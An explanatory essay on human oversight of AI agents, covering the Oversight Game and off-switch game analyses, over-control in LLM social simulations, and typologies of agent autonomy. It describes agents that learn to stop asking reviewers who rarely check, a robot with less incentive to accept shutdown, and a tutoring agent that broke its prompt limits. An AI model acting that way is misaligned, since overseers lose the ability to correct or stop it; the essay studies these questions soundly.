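In one of Overman and Bayati's test tasks, a user asks an agent to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 pm but doesn't say when the access should end. Going ahead has a 75% chance of costing 40 points, an expected loss of 30. Asking costs 3 points and overseeing costs 3, and both players bear all these costs. To make the payoffs differ, suppose that each question also costs the human 2 points for the interruption. In each box, the agent's payoff comes first:

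| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −30, −30 | −33, −33 |
| Agent asks | −33, −35 | −6, −8 |

The agent's payoffs are the shared part. The human's private part is 0 if the agent plays and −2 if it asks, so both assumptions hold. If the human trusts, the agent gains 3 points by switching from asking to playing, and the human gains 5. If the human oversees, the agent would lose 27 points by making the same switch, so it has no reason to do so.

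Suppose instead that the developer gives the agent 10 points whenever its proposed action runs and charges it for nothing else:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | 10, −30 | 10, −33 |
| Agent asks | 10, −35 | 0, −8 |

If the human oversees, the agent now gains 10 points by playing instead of asking, and the human loses 25. The theorem doesn't apply because this is not a potential game. In a potential game, the gains of whoever moves must add up to zero on a trip round the four boxes. The sum, starting at "asks, trusts", is 3 − 3 + 27 − 27 = 0 in the first table and 0 − 3 − 10 − 27 = −40 in the second.

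The ask-burden assumption can also fail by itself. If the human in the first table were a contractor who earned 5 points per question instead of losing 2, "asks, trusts" would give them −28. The agent would then gain 3 points by switching to playing, and the contractor would lose 2.

The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward. The theorem is then true by definition, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards, in which overseeing always means shutdown, only the human pays for questions, and the human values the proposed action at least as much as the agent does. Their proof assumes that the potential exists, but going round the boxes shows that it exists only if the two value the action equally. In both versions, then, the agent and the human already agree about outcomes, and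 the theorem describes what follows from that agreement more than it provides a way to produce it.

### Stuck at play and trust

The first table has a worse problem, although it satisfies every assumption. If the agent plays and the human trusts, each gets −30. The agent would lose another 3 points by asking a human who isn't checking, and the human would lose another 3 by checking an agent that isn't asking. Neither can do better by changing alone, though both would do much better if they changed together.

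A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choice. "Asks, oversees" is also a Nash equilibrium, with payoffs of −6 and −8. In a potential game, independent learners who keep improving their own policies will approach some Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

If the human oversees a fraction $x$ of the time, asking is better for the agent only when $30x > 3$, which means $x$ is above 10%. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands that came after 50 or more prompts. With these payoffs, an agent that learned from such reviewers would stop asking them.

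The theorem would still hold throughout, because it compares playing to asking given the human's current behavior, and a human who hardly ever checks loses nothing when the agent stops asking. It doesn't cover what would have happened if the human had checked.

### Paying for harm and for attention

To avoid relying on the agent's original goals, which may be unknown, Overman and Bayati give both players a new reward:

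$$R = -\lambda\,[\text{an unsafe action runs}] - c_{\text{ask}}\,[\text{the agent asks}] - c_{\text{over}}\,[\text{the human oversees}].$$

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The human has to know which actions are unsafe, but not which are useful. The human's effort incurs the penalty $c_{\text{over}}$ even on steps where the agent plays.

With a large enough penalty $\lambda$, the best joint policy never runs an unsafe action and uses as little oversight as safety allows. A safe policy costs at most $(c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}})/(1-\gamma)$, the cost of asking and overseeing at every step forever. If the penalty for one certain violation exceeds that amount, the violation is never worthwhile. A later version of the paper deals with policies that only risk a violation. If every unsafe policy has at least a probability $\eta$ of violating a rule, the new condition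 divides the required penalty by $\eta$, which makes it 100 times as large when $\eta$ is 1%.

This result holds only if the human can always turn an unsafe proposal into a safe action or a shutdown. It also describes the best joint policy, which the agent and human may not find through learning.

### A walk through forbidden squares

No person played the human in either experiment. In the first, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a 15-by-15 grid of four rooms from one corner to the opposite one, then froze it. They then declared a random quarter of the open squares forbidden, leaving at least one safe route. The agent had not been trained to avoid these squares, so it often walked onto them.

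One program then learned when the agent should ask, and another learned when the "human" should oversee. If both chose to involve the human, the system took a random safe step. The penalty was 50 points for a violation, 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing. Over 10,000 rounds of 32 walks, each program shifted its policy towards choices that had earned more points.

Violations fell to zero. Both programs intervened often at first, but after about 3,500 rounds they increasingly left safe squares alone and intervened near forbidden ones. The agent still reached the goal reliably, but by a less efficient route, so it scored lower on the original task than before. The new reward gave the programs little incentive to improve that score, because only a small penalty per step reflected the original task.

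In a variant called Lavaland, only the agent lost points for asking (0.05) and only the human lost points for overseeing (0.5). The programs again eliminated violations. The agent asked on about 40% of steps and the human oversaw on about 32%, so on at least 8% of steps the agent asked and the human did not oversee.

With these separate costs, Overman and Bayati's theorem guarantees only that when the agent benefits from switching to playing, the human loses at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\kappa$ is the largest gap between either player's reward and the shared one. Here $\kappa$ is 0.5, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the first grid, the limit is 200 points, the same as four violations. The theorem therefore explains little of the good result in Lavaland.

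### Two adapters of one language model

The second experiment is closer to the agents people use. It draws on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which an agent with tools receives incomplete instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each task into a map of about ten states, two of them risky on average. Overman and Bayati used 114 maps for training and 30 for testing.

Going ahead unchecked in a risky state carried a fixed chance, usually between 70% and 95%, of a penalty of 18 to 50 points. The penalty never occurred if the agent asked and the human oversaw. Finishing the task earned 30 points, stopping it safely earned fewer, and asking and overseeing each subtracted 3 points.

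Both players used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30.5 billion parameters. Each had its own adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The models read a description of the current state and answered with one word, without operating any tools.

| State | Choice | Early in training | After training (average of ten runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Agent asks | about 85% | 99.2% |
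| Risky | "Human" oversees | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Safe | Agent asks | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Safe | "Human" oversees | 40–50% | 2.7% |

The models recognised most of the risky states from the start, so training mainly taught them not to ask or check in the safe ones. It also helped that both began far above the 10% needed to escape "plays, trusts" in the smart-lock example. Reviewers who have already stopped checking would start below that threshold.

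Recognising risk was also easier than it would be in real work. The description of the smart-lock decision stated that the user had given a start time "but no end time". In the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, agents had to find such gaps themselves and often failed as a result.

For the whole smart-lock task, which has an earlier risky state as well, never asking earns −32 points on average, and asking and overseeing at every step earns about −18. Overman and Bayati put the score for intervening only at the two risky states at about +21. That figure seems to charge for one intervention instead of two, and to omit the 30% chance that the first one ends the task. With their own costs, the average is

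$$0.7 \times (27 - 12) + 0.3 \times (6 - 6) = 10.5.$$

Selective oversight still wins easily, and 10.5 is closer to the average of 8.6 that the trained models earned on the test tasks.

Training credited each choice only with the reward from its own step, which was enough because the penalties came immediately. The experiment therefore mostly tests the act-or-ask rule one decision at a time, and provides less evidence about the long-run planning that the Markov game was meant to capture.

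### Overseers who err, tire or cannot help

In both experiments, overseeing always prevented the violation when the agent asked. Suppose that in the smart-lock decision, overseeing prevents it only with probability $d$. By the act-or-ask rule, asking and overseeing is then worthwhile only if $30d > 6$, that is, $d > 0.2$. Below that threshold, the best joint policy is for the agent to stop asking.

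Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues found something similar in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the one-decision model that Overman and Bayati extend. A robot can act, switch itself off or let a human decide. It has reason to defer if it is unsure what the human wants and the human usually chooses well, but if the human often chooses badly, it may do better to act or switch itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot has less incentive to accept shutdown if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational.

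That certainty may be misplaced. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a flawed model of the human's preferences can easily change both how obedient a robot is and how much good it does. The Oversight Game's theorem is about true values, so it offers no protection if an agent underestimates a danger and mistakenly switches from asking to playing.

A novice programmer overseeing an agent may know that it shouldn't delete a file but not what it should do instead. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that if the human can only answer "do nothing", each question prevents harm by halting the work, which may discourage the agent from asking. They consider their method much better suited to experts, who can supply good corrections while the human and agent learn in a safe test environment.

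The model also leaves out reviewer fatigue, the problem that motivates it. The lay summary of *The Oversight Game*, for the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, warns that "if the AI asks too often, the human will stop giving useful responses". But in the model, the penalty for asking and the effectiveness of a check are the same the hundredth time as the first. A more realistic version could make the reviewer's fatigue, as in Turan's formula, part of the state. The theorem would still hold if both players continued to share a reward. The agent would then have to learn that a needless question now makes later checks less effective, which it couldn't do if training credited each choice only with the reward from its own step.

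### When the question is itself a warning

In the tool-use experiment, both models read the same description of each state, but a real agent may know something that its overseer does not. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies this case with a warehouse robot. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. She puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. Fetching the item is worth 430 points to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so on average she expects

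$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49.$$

She therefore lets the robot proceed, and would do so even if it asked, unless she treated the question as evidence. Asking carries a 100-point penalty, so a robot that expects her to approve the action anyway has no reason to ask. It keeps quiet and the shelf collapses. This is the "plays, trusts" trap again, except that one player now knows about the danger.

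The trap disappears if the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. She then infers from the question that the shelf is unsafe and stops the robot. In Tong's example, the robot is only 50% sure that she would mind the damage, but asking about a real hazard still gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 points on average.

If the robot and operator meet repeatedly, the operator can learn from the accidents, but only after they happen. Alternatively, the robot can keep asking about real hazards while she still ignores it. This results in a 100-point loss and another accident in the first round, but convinces her by the second. Tong shows when this is better than never asking, but not whether it is better than letting her learn from accidents. The proofs cover a simplified game in which one round never changes the physical situation in the next, and Tong did not test them with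 people or robots.

Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are rare enough to be informative. This standard is demanding for current guards such as SAFETY SENTRY, because only about one in six of SAFETY SENTRY's questions would be necessary in ordinary work. Tong's operator steps in only if she thinks the chance of a hazard is above 34%. If one in six of her robot's questions meant a real hazard, the chance would be about 17%, so she would go on trusting the robot.

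## Simulations in which tight prompts returned the designer's assumptions

Questions, checks and approvals control an agent while it works, but a designer can also control it beforehand through the instructions in its prompt. Detailed instructions can defeat the purpose of an agent whose job is to find something out, even though they usually seem safer because they leave less room for misunderstanding. *Over-control* means instructing an agent so specifically that its output mainly restates the designer's assumptions.

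The best-documented cases come from social simulations, in which language-model agents play people. Researchers observe the group's behaviour as the agents talk, spread rumours or make friends. The agents do not act on live systems, so a badly written prompt can undermine only the study's conclusions.

### A sales curve from two numbers

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, explore the problem with a thought experiment. They start from the Bass model (1969), which researchers have used to study the spread of products from colour televisions to renewable energy. They ask what would happen if language-model agents replaced the model's very simple consumers. They ran no simulation, so their argument is about the choices a designer would have to make.

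The Bass model describes how quickly people adopt a new product:

$$f(t) = [\,p + q\,F(t)\,]\,[\,1 - F(t)\,].$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of the population that has adopted the product by time $t$, and $f(t)$ is the share adopting it at that time. The number $p$ stands for the influence of advertising and the media, and $q$ for the influence of other people. The last bracket is the share that has not yet adopted it.

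Zeng and colleagues use $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.15$ as their baseline. At the start nobody has the product, so people adopt at a rate of 1% of the population per year. Once 40% have it, the rate is (0.01 + 0.15 × 0.4) × 0.6, or 4.2% a year. The rate peaks after about 17 years, when 47% have adopted, and then falls because fewer people are left to persuade. $F$ makes an S-shaped curve when plotted over time.

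Researchers can also simulate each consumer separately. Every year, consumer $i$ adopts if

$$x_1 < p \quad \text{or} \quad x_2 < q\,\frac{n_{i,a}}{n_i},$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, $n_i$ is the number of neighbours the consumer has, and $n_{i,a}$ is the number of those who have already adopted. If 40% of the neighbours have adopted, the consumer's chance of adopting that year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.94, or 6.9%, almost the same as the 7% in the first bracket of the equation.

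The rule in this model assumes that people imitate their neighbours, so the model can't show that they do. It shows what would follow from imitation, such as a peak in year 17 instead of year 1. A researcher can change $q$ or rearrange the neighbours and see how the curve changes. Here too, the curve in a sense restates the rule, but the rule is plainly an assumption.

### Writing the rule into the prompt

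The language-model version has 100 agents with personalities, among them Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist. Their decisions are supposed to emerge from conversation. But each step in the model represents a year, so a conversation lasting minutes has to stand for a year of contact. Without restrictions, the agents might talk about the weather or never stop talking, so the designer limits them to, say, ten rounds and tells them to discuss whether to adopt the product. Each restriction is sensible, but Zeng and colleagues say that together they turn "modelling decisions" into "staging decisions".

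The designer still has to specify how an agent decides whether to adopt. The prompt could list criteria, such as the price and the number of friends who have adopted, but then the agents would not need to talk, because the designer could give them those numbers directly. *Too human to model*, the journal version published in npj Complexity in 2026, gives a starker example in which an agent must adopt once it has seen the advertisements six times. If the program broadcasts two advertisements a year, all 100 agents adopt in the third year, regardless of what Novy tells Stony. The adoption curve jumps from 0% to 100% and reflects only the threshold of six and the broadcasting schedule.

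The prompt could also state Bass's own rule in words, but the simulation would then show nothing about why people buy things. Agents that followed the rule perfectly would produce the Bass curve, which a few lines of code could produce with almost no computation. Any difference from that curve would only show how badly a language model draws random numbers.

Letting the decision arise from the conversations instead creates other difficulties. The agents need a memory of earlier years. Stony has to remain cautious yet open to persuasion, and may adopt immediately because Novy "reminds" it of a success Stony never saw. If the resulting curve looks wrong, the designer has no $p$ or $q$ to adjust and has to rewrite prompts by trial and error. This can bring back over-control, because a designer who keeps rewriting until an S-shaped curve appears has selected the prompts for that curve, even if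 none of them mentions it.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that language-model agents are poorly suited to explaining how individual behaviour produces social patterns, and better suited to uses where the wording itself matters, such as mock trials and practice conversations for clinicians. But they may be too pessimistic about the missing controls. *CoBRA* (2025) describes a system in which the researcher specifies how strong an agent's bias should be. The system measures the bias with classic social science experiments, then adjusts the prompt, the model's internal activations or its training until the bias matches the specified strength.

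A bias set this way is as much an assumption as $q$ is, but the researcher knows its size and can vary it. The researcher could then use a simulation to measure how much confirmation bias it takes to split a group, without claiming that the agents developed the bias themselves. But an agent that shows the intended bias in a classic experiment may not show the same bias in a long conversation about something else.

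### The prompt designer's dilemma

Li and Wu (2025), in *Let It Go or Control It All?*, examined 22 simulations of this type and found patterns of what they call potential over-control in the prompts that set up agents' identities, memories, plans and actions. They say designers face a "methodological paradox". Descriptive prompts, which sketch a character and leave the rest to the model, produce inconsistent behaviour and results that are hard to interpret. Researchers add explicit instructions to fix this, but those instructions may then determine the outcome.

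Researchers don't always treat such instructions as a problem. *Beyond Static Responses*, Haase and Pokutta's 2025 survey of language models in social science, describes an opinion study whose agents tended to drift towards a consensus on scientifically accurate positions. When the researchers added prompts that activated confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, the group's opinions fragmented. Haase and Pokutta consider this a more realistic model of people.

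Prompting the agents to show confirmation bias probably does make the simulation more realistic, in that its output looks more like a human argument. But the researchers put the bias in, so they can't count it as a finding. Their result is closer to what the Bass model offers. It shows that agents with this bias end up divided, while the same agents without it tend to agree. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that confirmation bias is what divides people, because a prompt telling agents to distrust strangers might have produced the same split.

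### An audit of 42 simulations

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, tried to find out how common such problems are. They collected 42 studies of simulated societies from 2023 to 2025 and judged them by six criteria, whose initials form the name:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or personality, not only in name |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to statistics that the researcher supplies |
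| Memory | Agents carry what they have learned into later rounds |
| Minimal control | The prompt contains only what an agent needs to take part |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about |
| Realism | The researcher compares the results with data about people, not only with a theory |

An instruction violates minimal control if the simulation would still run without it but the reported effect might disappear. Telling agents to act sceptically is a violation, but telling them to talk to their neighbours is not, because there is no simulation without that instruction.

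Zhou and colleagues could not get the materials for eight of the 42 studies, so all their percentages describe the other 34. They report that 90.7% of studies broke at least one principle and that only three met all six. That would mean 31 of 34, or 91.2%, broke at least one. The difference is small, but no whole number of studies out of 34 gives 90.7%.

For the same audit, Zhou and colleagues asked five language models to read the instructions from each of the 34 studies. The models rated the instructions as too controlling in 65.3% of cases and correctly identified the purpose of the experiment in 47.6%. These percentages are shares of the 170 answers to each question (111 and 81 answers), not of the 42 studies.

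The 65.3% is probably too high. Two of the researchers also judged every study, and in their published verdicts they failed 16 of the 34 (47%) on minimal control. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models often misclassified personality descriptions as excessive control. Giving an agent the profile of an anxious introvert does constrain its behaviour, but a simulation of a varied population needs such profiles. A profile becomes over-control when the researcher chooses it to produce the result, for instance by making most agents highly aggressive and then reporting that the society is violent.

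The 47.6% measures whether a model can identify an experiment when asked to. An agent may never consider whether it is in an experiment during a simulation, and many of the original studies used older models than the five in the audit. Even if an agent recognises the experiment, that may not change how it behaves. In one of the experiments that Zhou and colleagues reran, agents often named the theory under test in their reasoning and used it to justify their choices, which is better evidence that recognition affects behaviour.

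### Five experiments rerun

Zhou and colleagues repeated five published simulations, first with the original set-up and then with a version that followed their principles.

| Experiment | Main change in the new version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Telephone game | No instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages drifted from the original faster |
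| Social balance | Agents inferred relationships from conversation | Share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% |
| Herd effect | Agents talked to peers instead of reading a tally of their answers | Agents switched answers less often |
| Friendship network | Newcomers talked to members instead of reading how many friends each had | The network resembled real data more closely |

Only the first two isolate over-control, because in those Zhou and colleagues removed a single instruction and kept the rest. In the fake-news experiment, 30 agents talked to each other for 20 rounds, and two of them started out with a false story. The original prompt told all the agents that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that they should do the same. When Zhou and colleagues deleted this instruction, many agents asked for independent verification before they would believe anything. The researchers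 also tried small changes of wording to see whether any edit of that size would have a similar effect, but the gap between the two prompts remained.

Zhou and colleagues say that the spread of belief "largely collapsed", but a third of the agents still believed the story at the end, so the instruction accounts for a bit less than half of the original 56%. The prompt told the agents to favour what they already believed, which could have made them resist a new claim. It didn't tell them that the story would spread. So the original study assumed the confirmation bias it reported, but the number of believers was a real result of the simulation, even though it depended heavily on a single instruction.

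In the telephone game, a purer case, agents passed a message along a chain to test how much it would change. The original prompt told each agent to pass it on "as accurately as possible", which nearly dictates the result. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 chains of 50 steps for each version of the prompt. When they removed the instruction, the messages lost their original meaning considerably faster. In several rounds, these messages were closer to those from a third version, which asked for as much inaccuracy as possible, than to those from the original prompt.

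However, deleting an instruction doesn't make a prompt neutral. People who play the telephone game know they are supposed to repeat the message faithfully, but an instruction only to relay it leaves the degree of faithfulness unspecified. GPT-3.5, the model in both of these experiments, may be more or less faithful by default than a person would be. The shorter prompt replaces the researcher's assumption with the model's default, and it is not obvious which is closer to how people spread rumours.

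In the social balance experiment, three agents repeatedly decide whether to be friends or enemies. According to social balance theory, groups settle into balanced patterns, in which all three are friends, two friends share an enemy, or all three are enemies. Each agent's original prompt specified who liked whom. In the new version, the agents had personalities and had to work out the relationships from a group conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell to 34%. When Zhou and colleagues introduced the changes separately, conversation alone made almost no difference, and hiding the purpose of the experiment had the largest effect.

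Again, the effect shrank but may not have disappeared. Each of the three agents likes or dislikes each of the other two, which gives 64 possible combinations. If both members of a pair must agree, only five of the 64 (8%) are balanced, and 34% is well above that. The comparison is rough, because agents that are simply polite to everyone will end up as three friends, which counts as balanced even if the theory plays no part.

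The friendship network, by contrast, came closer to the result the earlier researchers wanted when the prompt left out members' friend counts. In many real networks, a few members have a huge number of friends and most have few. The original simulation told each newcomer how many friends every member had, which hints that popularity should matter. In the new version, each newcomer held a short conversation with every member and chose friends based on its impressions. The resulting pattern was closer to Twitter data and fitted the expected mathematical form much better ($R^2$ of 0.93 instead of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect fit).

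Using conversations was also much more work than supplying friend counts, which are one number per member. With 300 agents joining one at a time, each run needs 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 conversations. Researchers who give agents a summary often do so just to save money, and over-control can be a side effect.

The reruns are good evidence that instructions can produce a large part of a reported effect. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because Zhou and colleagues chose the five experiments and used models that are now old (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, where named). Newer models generally follow instructions more closely, which could make over-control worse, and they may also recognise more experiments.

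### What a sparse prompt leaves open

Researchers can give less instruction to avoid determining the result, but the model then fills in whatever the prompt omits, and it may do so differently each time they change something else.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how price affects the sales of a phone charger. The researcher asks a simulated shopper whether they would buy the charger at 5 dollars, then asks again at 50 dollars. Because the prompt doesn't specify that the two chargers are the same, the model may treat the expensive one as a better product from a better brand. If it does, the shopper's answers reflect both price and quality, and the researcher can't separate the two. In an experiment with a real charger, quality would stay the same at both prices.

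The designer can resolve the ambiguity by describing the charger, the shop and the shopper's income. Each added detail leaves the model less to guess, but it also directs the model's attention. A simulated shopper whose prompt mentions a tight budget will probably talk about the budget. Telling the model that only the price varies also removes the ambiguity, but it reveals the purpose of the experiment, which Zhou and colleagues' principle of unawareness forbids. The designer therefore has to choose which error to accept based on the research question. If the question is about price alone, an ambiguous product is probably the more serious error.

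Even two prompts with the same content can produce very different simulated societies. In one set of simulations, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate with the other or exploit it. Changing only the format of the agents' character descriptions shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. Agents cooperated more with the plain format than with the descriptive one, so a researcher's choice of format could have determined whether they reported that language-model agents cooperate by default or exploit each other.

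The deletion test can't detect this problem because neither prompt contained an instruction to cooperate that could be deleted, and each prompt looks reasonable by itself. The researcher would have to run several versions of the prompt that ought to be equivalent and report how much the results vary. A 23-point drop in the number of believers means little if a change of layout could move the result by 76 points. Zhou and colleagues' check with reworded prompts is therefore very important for the fake-news result, though it changed only a few words and not the format.

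*Position* (2026), a paper subtitled "AI Agents Are Not (Yet) a Panacea for Social Simulation", argues that factors other than prompt wording can dominate the results, especially in studies meant to inform policy. These include the rules of interaction, the order in which agents act and the information they start with. For example, enthusiasm may spread faster if Novy always speaks first than if Stony does, and nothing in the prompts would explain the difference.

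Designers can try to avoid scripting the agents by specifying only what would count as a failure and intervening during the run when one occurs. This gives the agents more freedom, but the list of failures also contains assumptions. For example, if the designer of a simulated course counts missing homework as a failure and nudges the agents whenever students don't hand it in, the simulation can no longer show that a badly designed course makes students give up.

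### Detailed instructions that helped

Engineers have found cases where more detail works better. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) presents a two-agent system for writing constitutive models, the equations that predict how a material such as rubber responds to force. The Creator agent writes the model, and the Inspector agent checks whether it satisfies nine physical constraints.

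The standard prompts explain what each constraint requires and how to enforce it. To test the effect of these explanations, the researchers repeated the work on an artificial rubber dataset with prompts that only named the nine constraints. The agents became consistently less reliable. With the Kimi model, adding a second agent, the Inspector, raised the share of constraints met from 0% to 30%, which did not make up for the missing explanations. Opus had been a usefully sceptical Inspector with the full prompts but failed systematically with the short ones. The researchers treat this as a peculiarity of that model.

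The researchers wanted an equation that satisfies the constraints and fits the data. They knew the constraints in advance and left the equation to the agents. The nine explanations look like over-control by the deletion test, because the system still runs without them but largely stops producing models that obey physics. However, the researchers were not trying to discover whether language models obey physics when left alone.

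What matters, then, is whether the prompt fixes the same thing that the researcher wants to learn:

| Case | What the prompt fixes | What the researcher wants |
|---|---|---|
| Bass rule in a prompt | How agents decide to adopt | An explanation of how people adopt |
| Fake news | That agents have confirmation bias | To know whether agents show confirmation bias |
| Telephone game | That agents aim for accuracy | To know how much messages change |
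| Rubber | Nine physical constraints | An equation that also fits the data |

The prompt supplies much of the answer in the first three rows, but in the last it narrows the search without fixing the answer. So the paradox that Li and Wu describe is mainly a problem for discovery. When the requirements are already known, the designer wants an output that restates them.

This holds only if somebody can check the result without relying on the same assumptions. In the rubber case, the researchers could compare the equation's predictions with data that predated the agents' work. A designer who writes the requirements, the prompt and the test may build the same misunderstanding into all three. If an accountant wrongly believes that a discount applies before tax, the agent will implement it that way and the accountant's test will pass. More detail in the prompt would make the error more consistent.

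The rubber result also comes from a single system, and the short prompts were extremely brief. The result shows that naming a constraint is not enough, but it doesn't show that adding detail always helps.

### What to specify for a working agent

Zeng and colleagues largely exempt working agents from their argument. An assistant may follow very specific rules about how to call tools, retrieve knowledge and organise its memory, and users judge it by how well it does the job, not by how well it imitates people. This exemption seems right for most tasks. The agents that Trinh and colleagues tested did far worse when details were missing, so a user who knows what counts as a quick pit stop should write it down, since that is the user's decision and not something for the agent to discover.

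But people also give working agents open questions. Suppose a website keeps timing out, and its owner tells a coding agent, "The database is causing the timeouts. Find the slow query and fix it." Nearly every database has a slowest query, so the agent will find one, speed it up and report success. If the real cause is an overloaded mail server, the report only repeats the owner's theory with technical detail added. Reviewing the agent's plan first probably wouldn't help, even though users review plans more critically than single commands, because the plan follows the owner's own reasoning.

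"The website keeps timing out. Find out why" is a vaguer instruction than one that blames the database, but a better one. The owner can still mention that they suspect the database and ask the agent for evidence against that suspicion. The owner can also check whether the timeouts stop, whereas a simulated society has no such test. An overly tight prompt therefore usually wastes an afternoon when the task is a repair, but in a simulation it may mislead people for years. The difference disappears when an agent's task also lacks a test, such as researching whether a company is a good investment after being told that it is undervalued.

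All these cases assume that the agent follows its prompt. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes an agent that often didn't. The agent asks introductory physics students questions to bring out how they think, and must not teach them because that would distort the measurement. If the agent hints that a heavy ball and a light ball fall at the same rate, and the student then says so, the agent has recorded its own hint, much as the rumour researchers recorded their own request for accuracy.

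The developers' attempts to enforce the limit through the prompt went wrong in unexpected ways. Banning certain phrases made the agent produce more of the banned behaviour, and an example meant to clarify one point affected unrelated answers. The developers found these failures by running conversations with simulated students; reading the prompt revealed none of them. Simulated students built to behave badly exposed more failures than typical ones did. Later versions of the prompt brought smaller improvements, and some faults came back after the developers had fixed them.

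This is one agent's history, not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how often a ban backfires. Its conclusion, which fits the Tencent experiment on lost prohibitions, is that a prompt can make an agent behave well most of the time, but an agent that must reliably stay within a limit will eventually need enforcement outside the model.

A tight prompt can therefore fail because the agent follows it so closely that its findings are worthless, or because the agent doesn't follow it at all. The remedies for these two failures are reasonably compatible because they apply to different parts of the task. A designer can strictly limit what the agent may do, and have the surrounding program enforce those limits, while leaving open what the agent may conclude. For example, the owner of the website could forbid any change to the live system and still let the agent look anywhere for the cause.

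An agent's authorised scope can also act as an assumption about the answer. An agent that may read only the database's files will look for the cause in the database, even if its prompt never mentions a theory. There are often good reasons to keep the scope narrow, such as protecting customers' private emails on the mail server. The agent then needs a way to report that it has found no convincing cause within its limits, and the owner has to decide whether to widen them.

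## Attempts to classify where humans stand among agents

The website's owner may not be the only human who decides what the agents do. Suppose the owner employs a developer, who asks a coding agent to find out why the site keeps timing out and fix it. This lead agent starts two subagents, one to search the logs and one to change the code. An automated check allows or blocks each command. The developer talks only to the lead agent, can interrupt it at any time, and must approve any change to the live site. When the agents finish, a colleague reviews their pull request and decides whether to merge it.

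Whether this arrangement has a human in the loop depends on the person and the action. The developer is in the loop for changes to the live site and on the loop for everything else. The colleague is in the loop for the merge but knows nothing about the run until then.

Several typologies of human roles exist, but none is used by most researchers or has been shown to work. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels date from 1978, and other groups have published typologies since 2025. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) write that there is "no common framework for describing human-LLM roles during decision making" and propose a typology of their own.

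### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Plans the work and approves any suggested action before it runs |
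| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit or take over |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves, refuses, or supplies what is missing, such as a password |
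| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Can read the activity log and shut everything down |

Feng and colleagues describe one agent writing the same economic report at all five levels, with the same model and tools, to show that the level of autonomy is a design choice. At L3 the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At L4 it picks a format and asks the user only to confirm it. A designer can therefore give an agent a lot of autonomy or a little, regardless of how capable it is.

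The "user" here is whoever issued the request, human or AI. In the website example, the developer is the lead agent's user, and the lead agent is the user of both subordinates. Because its user is the lead agent, the agent that changes the code could be at L1, the lowest level of autonomy, where the user directs everything the agent does, without any human seeing its work before the review. The scheme does not cover the colleague who does that review, because the colleague issued no request.

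Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its tools and environment. Testers would first run the agent without help, then increase user involvement until it reached a set success rate. Feng and colleagues have not carried out this test, and it seems to reintroduce capability as a factor in the levels. Two agents could be designed to be equally independent, both carrying on whether or not anybody advises them. If one reaches the success rate alone and the other needs advice to reach it, the first gets L5 and the second gets a lower level.

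### One agent at several levels

The five levels are hard to apply to the website example even if we consider only the developer and the lead agent:

| Action | Who can stop it beforehand | Who examines it afterwards | Developer's nearest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the logs | The automated check | Nobody | Observer, but able to interrupt |
| Settling on a likely cause | The developer, in conversation | The colleague, if the pull request explains it | Consultant |
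| Changing a file | The automated check | The colleague | Observer, but able to interrupt |
| Restarting the live mail server | The automated check, then the developer | Nobody | Approver |
| Merging the change | The colleague | Nobody | None |

Feng and colleagues might reply that the agent is at L4, since an L4 user can specify in advance which actions need approval and leave the rest to the agent. But L4 would then include agents that differ in the most important respect, which is whether the developer can refuse a bad action. For example, two L4 agents might each take 1,000 actions a day, including 20 deletions, and stop 20 times to involve the developer. If one stops before every deletion and the other stops only when it needs a password, the developer can refuse a bad deletion only with the first. With the second, $d$ is zero for deletions however carefully the developer reads.

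Certifying an agent at its highest permitted level avoids understating its freedom, but it doesn't show the developer which actions will run without approval. A list of those actions is more useful than the level for deciding how to supervise the agent. Even if each stage of the work had its own level, as Parasuraman and colleagues proposed, restarting a mail server and editing a file would get the same level, because both belong to the stage of carrying out an action.

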